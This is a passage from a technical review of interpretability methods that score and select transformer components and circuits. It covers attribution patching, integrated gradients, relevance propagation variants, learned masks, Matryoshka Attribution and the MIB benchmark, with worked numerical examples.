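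For a handful of flagged heads, exact patching is better because it takes one forward pass per head and has no approximation error. Corrections are more attractive when there are thousands of flagged neurons. Zhang and Wang say their method scales to large models because one Hessian-vector product can cover all components together. However, this product also includes the effects of the components' changes on each other. In the A × B example, neither component has curvature of its own, so A's correction should be zero. The joint product adds 0.5 and turns the correct estimate of −1 into −0.5, the same score that integrated gradients gives on the joint path. Keeping the corrections separate would require one product per component, which takes more compute than patching.

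Zhang and Wang also mention a follow-up method, Guided-AP, which combines estimates with exact patching. It patches a few components, uses the results to estimate how attribution patching tends to err, and adjusts the remaining estimates.

### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

Even a perfectly computed score may not answer a researcher's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties that many people had regarded as advantages. They studied a model's input features, such as the income on a loan application, but similar problems can arise for components because a component's activation is an input to the rest of the network.

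A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on some baseline, such as an input of all zeros. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to input features.

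Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who uses such scores to learn how the model behaves near a particular input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the chance of getting the loan. Any rule for turning scores into answers has a sensitivity, which is its probability of saying yes when the true answer is yes, and a specificity, which is its probability of saying no when the true answer is no. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in question. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every such rule,

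specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and says yes 70% of the time reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so the scores are not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. A simple case has one feature with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model P outputs the feature's value. Model Q's output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases P's output and, if Q's output keeps falling, decreases Q's.

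The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, as an input of all zeros usually does. It also assumes that the possible models include some that behave in any given way near the input and follow other linear pieces further away, as ReLU networks can. If the model is known to be linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and the scores do reveal its behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the worst case is relevant to networks that people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient,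 sometimes did much better on tables, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

The theorem is consistent with the success of integrated gradients in the tanh example. The goal there was to find the effect of moving a all the way to its replacement value, and for a single component a complete score gives exactly that. The same score would be a poor guide to the effect of making the component slightly stronger. Like Shapley values, a complete score also can't show the effect of removing one component when several share the total. On the joint path, A gets the same −0.5 whether the output is A × B or 0.5A + 0.5B.

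*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about features that carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models can rank such features in different orders, and no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters for any ranking meant to hold for more than one trained model.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the question exactly and then use a method that answers it directly. For instance, researchers can test whether an output depends on a feature by varying the feature many times and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels that might contain a watermark more than 90% of the time, without any false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. This takes far more compute than a gradient. For components, the direct test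 is usually an ablation, and learned masks optimise the ablation's result instead of estimating it.

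## What do methods that pass relevance backwards through the network add?

Like the gradient, relevance propagation scores every component in one backward pass. It uses fixed rules to divide the output among the components that produced it. The method began as a way to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers but stopped at the attention heads, because the aim was to rank them. More recent versions continue down to single neurons, and one is a modified form of attribution patching.

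### Dividing the output layer by layer

Each unit j has a relevance R_j, which is the share of the output that the method credits to it. At the top, the relevance is the output itself, such as a logit. The basic rule then passes R_j down to the units i that feed into j, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = the sum over all units j of (w_ij x_i / z_j) R_j

Here x_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight from i to j, and z_j is the sum of the contributions w_ij x_i to unit j. The rule is called the ε-rule because researchers add a small number ε to z_j to avoid dividing by zero.

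Suppose neurons A and B have activations of 3 and 2 and feed the output with weights of 2 and −1. The output is 6 − 2 = 4. A's relevance is (6/4) × 4 = 6 and B's is (−2/4) × 4 = −2, so the total is still 4. If two earlier neurons contributed 1 and 2 to A's activation, they receive 2 and 4 of A's relevance of 6. The method keeps dividing relevance this way until it reaches the component the researcher wants to score.

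In a linear network like this one, relevance equals the effect of zero ablation. Setting A to zero lowers the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6. Multiplying the gradient by the activation also gives 6, so this method differs from relevance propagation only where the network is non-linear.

When a non-linear function has only one input, that input receives all the relevance. In the tanh example, an activation of 3 produces an output of 0.995, so the activation receives a relevance of 0.995, or 0.332 per unit of activation. This ratio, the propagation coefficient, is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, while the gradient is the slope of the curve at that point, 0.00987. For an ablation from 3 to 0, the coefficient gives 0.332 × (−3) = −0.995, which is exact, whereas the gradient gives −0.030. But if patching lowers the activation from 3 to 1, the true effect is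 −0.233. The coefficient gives −0.663 and the gradient −0.020, so the propagation rule has the larger error.

### Rules for transformers

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the parts of a transformer that the ε-rule doesn't cover. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, which is short for relevance patching, put a similar set of rules into attribution patching. They keep the change in activation δ but replace the gradient g with the propagation coefficient ρ:

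RelP score = δ·ρ

These methods take no more passes than attribution patching. Researchers implement them by leaving the forward pass unchanged and treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass.

| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | all relevance goes to the input | same |
| Normalisation | scaling factor held constant | same |
| Gate (a product of two activations) | half to each | same |
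| Attention | half to the values, half to the attention weights and back to queries and keys | all to the values, with attention weights held constant |

The normalisation rule corrects a serious error in the gradient's estimate. Suppose the residual stream has just two numbers, (5, 0), and the model divides it by its length, 5, and reads the first number, giving 1. Patching changes the stream to (0, 5), so the result falls to 0. The gradient estimates no change, because it adds −1 for the lower first number and +1 for a shorter stream, even though patching leaves the length at 5. The normalisation rule holds the length constant and gives −5/5 = −1, which is correct. The rule would be wrong for an ablation that shrinks the stream, because it leaves out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found to be part of self-repair.

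Halving the score at gates prevents double counting when a component feeds both sides of the product. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input of 3 that is multiplied by 4 on one side and by 5 on the other. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 360, twice the correct score. But if a component feeds only one side, the gradient already gives the correct score, and halving makes it too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for components that contribute more to one side than to the other.

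The two methods differ most in how they handle attention. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so a component that only affects where a later head attends gets no credit through that head.

### How closely does RelP match patching?

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, where normalisation causes large errors. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly because RelP holds the attention weights constant.

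A correlation of this kind can depend heavily on a few very large effects, so 0.956 doesn't guarantee that the smaller effects are in the right order. The test also used whole blocks and the residual stream, which are few enough to patch exactly. Fast estimates are more useful for neurons, where the evidence comes mainly from circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied RelP to individual neurons on four subject-verb agreement tasks. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings.

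### When attention shifts to another token

Both gradients and single removals can underrate a component that affects attention scores. A head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0, and that their values, the information the head would copy, are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by attention:

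| Scores | Attention weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.997 | |
| 0, 5, 0 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.993 | −0.003 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.330 |

Setting one high score to zero moves its weight to the other high-scoring token, which has the same value. Setting both to zero does about 50 times as much damage as the two single changes added together. This is the same pattern as max(A, B), but within a single head. Edin and colleagues call it attention self-repair and prove that it also makes the gradient small. With s for the weights and v for the values, the slope of the output with respect to score j is

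slope_j = s_j × the sum over all tokens k of s_k (v_j − v_k)

For the first token, the second token's term is zero because the two tokens have equal values, and the third token's term is tiny because its weight is only 0.00336. The slope is therefore 0.498 × 0.00336 × 1 = 0.0017, so lowering the first token's score by 5 has an estimated effect of −0.008.

Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 for the backward pass, dividing the scores by 2 first. The weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The third token now has enough weight for the difference in values to show up in the slope, which is ½ × 0.480 × 0.039 × 1 = 0.0095, where the ½ comes from dividing the scores by 2. The estimated effect grows to −0.047 for each high score, or −0.095 for the pair. GIM also holds the normalisation factor constant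 and halves the gradient at products.

GIM's estimate for the pair is still less than a third of the true joint effect, but more than five times as large as the ordinary gradient's. For a single score, though, its estimate is about 14 times the true removal effect of −0.003. GIM trades accuracy on single removals for a better estimate of joint ones. Edin and colleagues say that which effect to estimate depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a disturbance will affect all the interacting scores.

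Attention self-repair occurred in every input examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and GIM's softmax came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did. On a circuit benchmark, GIM scored highest on one of the two measures and about the same as EAP-IG on the other.

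The team also used GIM to rank input tokens across seven models and six datasets. GIM did better than older gradient methods in nearly all cases, and beat AttnLRP in most of the combinations where both ran. Much of the improvement came from the two borrowed rules, halving and the constant normalisation factor. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the score for how much the answer depended on the top-ranked tokens was 0.59 with all three changes. Removing halving lowered it to 0.09, removing the constant normalisation factor lowered it to 0.37, and using the ordinary softmax gradient lowered it to 0.53. On one fact-checking set with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ordinary softmax gradient did better, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.51 for all three changes.

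### Are these corrections too local?

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang reported that GIM estimated the effects of individual heads significantly less accurately than plain attribution patching did in 12 of 13 tests. For IOI in GPT-2, the average error for the top five heads was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% without it. This result is expected from the attention example, since the test measured single removals. Zhang and Wang note that GIM was designed for a different goal, finding faithful circuits. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that, conversely, accurate estimates of single effects do not imply a faithful circuit.

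Zhang and Wang also say that GIM corrects only for local curvature and so misses most of the error, which they trace to later layers. But their evidence on local curvature comes from the activation function of the patched neuron, while GIM and RelP also change the backward pass in every later layer. The measured errors are therefore stronger evidence against using GIM for single removals than the curvature argument is. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their tests because it scores parts of a different size.

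### A preserved total is not a removal effect

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that relevance can depend on how a programmer writes a calculation. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, LRP splits the 24 equally between the 4 and the pair, then splits the pair's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and removing any one input by setting it to zero lowers the output by 24 in either case.

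No rule can fix this mismatch while keeping the total the same, because the three scores add up to 24 and the removal effects add up to 72. Integrated gradients on a joint path had the same problem with A × B.

These methods don't always preserve the total relevance either. AttnLRP's softmax rule assigns part of the relevance to a constant term, which does not pass it further down. In the three-token example, about 0.498 of relevance reaches the attention weights, but the two high scores together receive only 0.008. *HiLRP* (2026) measured the loss in vision transformers, which process images. AttnLRP's rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were held constant. But AttnLRP's rule located objects better in one of these models.

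Researchers also choose the rules by hand, and the choice can matter a great deal. Achtibat and colleagues raised an earlier method's score on a vision transformer from 2.53 to 6.06 by switching to a rule for linear layers that favours positive contributions. They saw no need for that rule in language models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes the choice of whether to count a neuron's effects through later MLP blocks. Leaving them out underrates neurons that act this way, but including them can credit both an earlier and a later neuron with the same effect. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the basic operations that software records during the forward pass, so researchers don't have to write rules for each new kind of layer. Someone still has to choose the rule for each operation.

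### Agreement with real removals

You et al. removed input tokens one at a time from BERT, an older language model, and compared the effects with relevance scores. On short film reviews, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the removal effects. The correlation was 0.52 for relevance scores computed with the attention weights held constant, and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two relevance methods were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The removals were somewhat artificial, since masking a token gives the model an unusual input.

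Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the method with constant attention weights, but they used a different test. They removed many tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and compared the results. In You and colleagues' version of this test on short reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.83, while ranking tokens by the true effect of removing each one alone scored only 0.78. A ranking can therefore be good for choosing which tokens to remove together but poor for estimating the effect of removing each one alone.

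The language model Phi-1.5 completes "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to identify a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the experiment doesn't show that the model needed the first one to answer "Arctic".

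*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* provides a more systematic check in Pythia-1B. The researchers tested the final circuit by intervention, and all 18 of its neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. But the researchers had used RelP to choose the 1,024 candidates they tested, so the circuit could not include any neuron that RelP ranked too low to be tested.

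## How is a circuit selected from the scores, and how well do the methods perform?

Once every component or connection has a score, the researcher chooses which ones to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical circuit search as these two stages, scoring and selection. A poor selection rule can produce a bad circuit even when the scores are good.

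### From scores to a circuit

EAP-IG, the common method of scoring connections, is a good example of the whole procedure. The researcher collects pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and scores the connection from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (u's clean output − u's corrupted output) · (average slope of Y at v's input)

and then averages the scores over all pairs. A positive score means that the connection supports the right answer. EAP does the same with a single slope, measured on the clean prompt.

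*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of averaging the slope. The first moves the input token vectors from corrupted to clean in steps, and the network computes everything else, so five steps take five passes. The second moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so five steps take 160 passes in a 32-layer model.

The simplest selection rule is top-k, which keeps the k connections with the highest scores. Another is to keep every connection whose score is above a threshold, in which case the circuit's size depends on the scores. Either rule can select connections that lead nowhere. Suppose a small network has two components, A and B, and four connections:

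| Connection | Score |
|---|---|
| input → A | 0.9 |
| B → output | 0.5 |
| input → B | 0.4 |
| A → output | 0.1 |

Top-k with k = 2 selects input → A and B → output. These connections don't form a path, so no information about the prompt reaches the output. Greedy search prevents this by building the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into a part already in the circuit. Here it adds B → output and then input → B, which together connect the input to the output.

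Mueller and colleagues used top-k for nearly every method they tested, because greedy search made a real difference for only one method. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how irrelevant numbers in a prompt sway a model's answers. They took the top-ranked connections and dropped any that were not connected to the rest, which would leave an empty circuit in the example above.

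The researcher must also decide what to do with components that have negative scores. These components, such as the copy-suppression heads in the IOI task, make the right answer less likely. Ranking by signed score leaves them out and gives a circuit that does the task as well as possible, while ranking by absolute value includes them and gives a circuit that behaves more like the full model.

### Why the k best components may not be the best set of k

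Choosing the components with the highest scores can miss the best circuit, because each component has one fixed score, while the value of adding it depends on what the circuit already contains. The earlier formula, output = max(A, B) + 0.2C with all three components at 1, is an example. Single removals rank C first, but C alone gives an output of 0.2, while A alone gives 1. Shapley values rank A and B first, but that pair gives 1, while A and C give 1.2.

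Step-by-step pruning takes this into account. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection and tests the next one in the pruned model.

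With a threshold of 0.1, this procedure deletes A from the three components because B makes up for it. B is then necessary, so it stays, as does C, which leaves the best pair. But if the procedure had tested B first, it would have kept A instead, so the circuit depends on the order of the tests. The method also needs at least one run for every connection. Syed and colleagues outperformed this exact-patching method on two of three tasks with EAP, even though EAP's scores are inaccurate.

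Sometimes no ranking at all can give the best set at every size. Suppose that

output = A × B + 0.6C

The best single component is C, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is A and B, which give 1. A ranking that starts with C can't have A and B as its top two.

### Learned masks

A learned mask searches for a good set directly. Every component gets a mask value z between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes a mixture, z times its normal activation plus (1 − z) times the replacement. The researcher then uses gradient descent to find the mask values that minimise

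loss = damage to the behaviour + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The number λ is the penalty added to the loss for each component kept. In the max(A, B) example, let the damage be the drop in output from 1.2. With λ = 0.3, keeping only A gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, keeping A and C gives 0.6, and keeping all three gives 0.9, so the best circuit is A or B alone. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so adding C now lowers the loss. At both values of λ, the best mask keeps only one of A and B, because the method scores the whole set at once.

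A mask value between 0 and 1 is a problem, because a circuit either includes a component or doesn't. One solution is to compute the mask as sigmoid(s/τ), where s is a learned score and τ is a temperature that falls during training. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a score of 1, lowering the temperature from 50 to 0.1 raises the mask value from 0.505 to 0.99995. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson introduced alongside optimal ablation, instead draws the mask values at random. At least three-quarters of the draws for a connection are exactly 0 or 1, and the rest fall in between.

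Training a mask can be unstable, and the resulting circuit depends on λ and other settings. Each value of λ also gives a circuit of only one size, so a researcher who wants circuits of ten sizes has to train at least ten masks. A single ranking gives circuits of every size with no extra computation.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September 2026, propose training a single mask for all sizes. Each component has a learned score, which starts at zero. Every training step then goes as follows:

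1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random budget k, which is the number of components the circuit may keep.
2. Find the constant c for which the mask values sigmoid(s + c), one for each component's score s, add up to k.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, mixing each component's activation with its activation on the corrupted prompt according to the mask.
4. Measure how strongly the model prefers the clean prompt's answer to the corrupted prompt's answer.
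5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to strengthen that preference.

Suppose that three components have reached scores of 2, 0 and −2. The mask values for two budgets are:

| Budget | c | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| k = 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The mask values must add up to k, so raising one means lowering others, and the method needs no λ. Increasing k raises every mask value without changing their order. After training, the researcher sorts the components by score and keeps the top k, for any choice of k, so no mask is left partly open. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

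Arora and colleagues prove that, after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are approximately a weighted form of integrated gradients on a joint path, minus their average. Later steps differ because they measure slopes in a model where the low-scoring components are already mostly replaced. In the max(A, B) example, once A has a high score and B a low one, raising B's mask value no longer helps.

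Forcing the circuits to nest could do harm in cases like A × B + 0.6C. To see how often this might matter, Arora and colleagues trained two older kinds of mask separately at several sizes. On average, the larger circuit contained 97% of the smaller circuit's components with one kind of mask and 90% with the other. This suggests that nesting does little harm for heads and MLP blocks, although both kinds of mask rely on gradient descent and could miss the same unusual sets of components.

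Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights. They report that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a small share of the changes made by its later training.

### A common test for circuits

Researchers used to test each new method on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes the prompts, the corrupted versions and the measures. It has four tasks:

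- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt
- ARC, a set of school science questions, in an easy and a challenge version

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark leaves out most model-task pairs where the model performs badly. Anyone can submit scores or circuits to a public leaderboard, which tests them on private prompts.

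MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (Y(C) − Y(∅)) / (Y(N) − Y(∅))

Y is again the logit difference. Y(N) is its value in the full model, Y(∅) is its value when every component has its activation from the corrupted prompt, and Y(C) is its value when only the components outside the circuit do. An empty circuit therefore scores 0, and a circuit that has the same logit difference as the full model scores 1.

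One circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on its size, so MIB tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. It then combines the results into two measures:

CPR = the area under f(C_k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = the area between f(C_k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and rises when a circuit does the task either worse or better than the model. Mueller and colleagues select components by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

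The table shows results for the three combinations on which all five methods ran.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CPR | CMD | IOI, Qwen: CPR | CMD | Colours, Qwen: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
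| UGS mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

Across the benchmark, EAP-IG on inputs had the best average on both measures. Exact patching and UGS ran only on the smaller models, because exact patching took more than a week on the larger ones and UGS needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. One method makes no interventions and scores connections by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input. It usually beat a random order but did worse than EAP-IG.

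For IOI in Qwen, EAP-IG gave much better circuits than exact patching on both measures, whereas plain EAP did better only on CMD. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, which may partly explain why it did worse than EAP-IG. They also note that the exact effects of single connections may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Arora and colleagues later found the same problem with whole heads and MLP blocks. Ranking them by the exact effect of corrupting each one gave a lower CPR than Matryoshka Attribution in all 12 combinations, by 0.92 on average. Ranking them by the exact effect of restoring each one in a corrupted run did no better than a random order, and the two fell short of Matryoshka Attribution by an average of 1.78 and 1.79. This would be expected if the behaviour needs many components at once.

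### From EAP-IG to the 2026 leaderboard

Later in 2025, three teams entered the circuit part of a shared task based on MIB. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues used EAP-IG's scores but improved the selection in three ways. They recomputed the scores on random resamples of the prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved part of the circuit for connections with positive scores, and chose the final set by integer programming instead of a greedy rule. A third team scored entire paths from input to output. Its circuits reached a CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 but only 0.35 in Qwen, barely above a random order.

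Arad and colleagues conclude that the teams made notable gains, but some of these gains look smaller on a like-for-like comparison. Their tables label all results as coming from the private test, while the figures for the older methods match MIB's public-test results. MIB also published private-test figures, which allow a fairer comparison of CPR on IOI:

| Model | EAP-IG on inputs | Averaged scores | Improved selection |
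|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.89 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| Qwen | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Gemma | 3.03 | not run | 3.01 |
| Llama | 2.04 | not run | 2.39 |

Averaging still comes out ahead in both models, but improved selection now helps only in Llama.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that a version of Matryoshka Attribution that scores connections was first on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. For heads and MLP blocks, Matryoshka Attribution also beat every other method they tested, but its margin over the best alternatives was small. Training masks with older methods at many sizes and using the best one at each size came within 0.21 of its CPR on average. That took about 50 times as much compute, so the main advantage of Matryoshka Attribution for heads and MLP blocks is that it needs less compute.

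### Can a circuit be too faithful?

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits, averaged over their sizes, favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for allowing this. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for failure at others.

In a hypothetical comparison, method P's circuits match the model exactly at every size, while method Q's have a faithfulness of 0 at sizes up to 20%, 3 at 50%, and 1 at 100%.

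| | CPR | CMD | CPR with faithfulness capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Method Q | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

CPR ranks Q above P, even though Q finds no working circuit smaller than half the model among the sizes tested. CMD ranks P above Q. Owusu and colleagues used the cap, which also ranks P higher but gives a circuit the full score no matter how far it overshoots.

The area also depends mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections cover half the range of sizes, and those with up to 1% cover a hundredth, even though small circuits are the ones researchers hope to understand. A random order scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from about 0 at half the connections to 1 when the circuit is the entire model, forming a triangle with area ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

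Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that they call compactness. For each size, they compute the share of prompt pairs on which the circuit prefers the clean prompt's answer to the corrupted prompt's answer. With acc_i for this share at size k_i,

compactness = the sum over i of (log k_{i+1} − log k_i) × (acc_i + acc_{i+1})/2, divided by (log k_n − log k_1)

where k_1 is the smallest size and k_n the largest. The share can't exceed 1, and the logarithm gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 10% to 100%. If a random order succeeds only between 50% and 100%, it now earns about 0.05.

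Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every type of component tested, but its lead on compactness was much smaller, and it was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat. Compactness also has a weakness as a measure, since a circuit that barely prefers the right answer counts the same as one that matches the model.

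The leaderboard result should be read with the training objective in mind, because Matryoshka Attribution maximises the logit difference averaged over uniformly random circuit sizes, and CPR is nearly the same average. The method is therefore very good at finding parts of a model that do a task better without the rest. It is less clear whether those parts explain the model. On validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2, its connection-level circuits had a CPR of 10.59. Their CMD must be at least 9.59, because the area between f and 1 can't be smaller than the difference between their averages. A random order has a CMD of 0.75. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 normally does the task should use circuits chosen for a low CMD.

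### Heads, neurons or learned features?

The choice of unit affects how small a circuit can be. MIB counts a head or MLP block as all of its outgoing connections. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and only three matter for a task, a connection-level circuit can include just those three, while a head-level circuit has to include all 100. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is why circuits made of whole components did badly on their benchmark.

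Owusu and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters. They looked for the connections through which an irrelevant number in the prompt makes a wrong answer more likely. With faithfulness capped at 1, EAP-IG's connection-level circuits had a CPR of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for the corresponding component-level circuits.

Neurons are much smaller units than heads, but many researchers expected neuron circuits to be large. They thought models spread each concept over many neurons, so they often used sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but training the autoencoder takes extra compute, and the rewritten activations never match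 the originals exactly.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that neuron circuits can be small. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". For each of four sentence types, they scored components on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. They measured faithfulness and completeness, which is the faithfulness score of everything outside the circuit. A good circuit has a completeness near 0, because the rest of the model should fail without it.

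About a hundred of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control whether it chose a singular or a plural verb. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because the study counted a neuron separately at each token position. These neurons don't carry out the task by themselves, because the circuits consisted only of neurons and the attention heads continued to work normally. The result also covers only one simple choice between two verb forms.

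Neurons looked worse than sparse-autoencoder features in earlier studies partly because those studies used the individual numbers in an MLP block's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP then closed the remaining gap.

In another part of MIB, sparse-autoencoder features had no advantage even over the numbers in the residual stream. The aim was to find where a model represents a particular fact, such as which of four options is correct. Mueller and colleagues trained masks to select the units that seemed to hold this fact, replaced the units' values with those from another prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. On the easy science questions, averaged over layers, the prediction was right 63% of the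 time in Gemma with residual-stream numbers and 54% with sparse-autoencoder features. In Llama, the figures were 69% and 55%.

The best scoring method may also depend on the unit being ranked. RelP worked very well for neurons in the agreement study, which also describes it as the best attribution method on MIB. But RelP had an average CPR of only 0.72 when Arora and colleagues ranked heads and MLP blocks on MIB's validation prompts, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP and 1.30 for integrated gradients with 10 steps. RelP does not count a component's role in directing attention, but that explains little of the gap, because a version that passes gradients through the queries and keys reached only 0.85.

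## Do different methods and datasets give the same ranking?

Researchers compare rankings and circuits directly to see whether different methods choose the same components, and whether one method chooses the same components when run on different prompts. Benchmarks such as MIB don't show this, because they test how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, and two methods with similar scores may have chosen different components.

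### Measuring agreement

A rank correlation compares two complete rankings. Spearman's version, for rankings without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The Jaccard index compares two sets, such as two circuits:

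J = (number of components in both) / (number of components in at least one)

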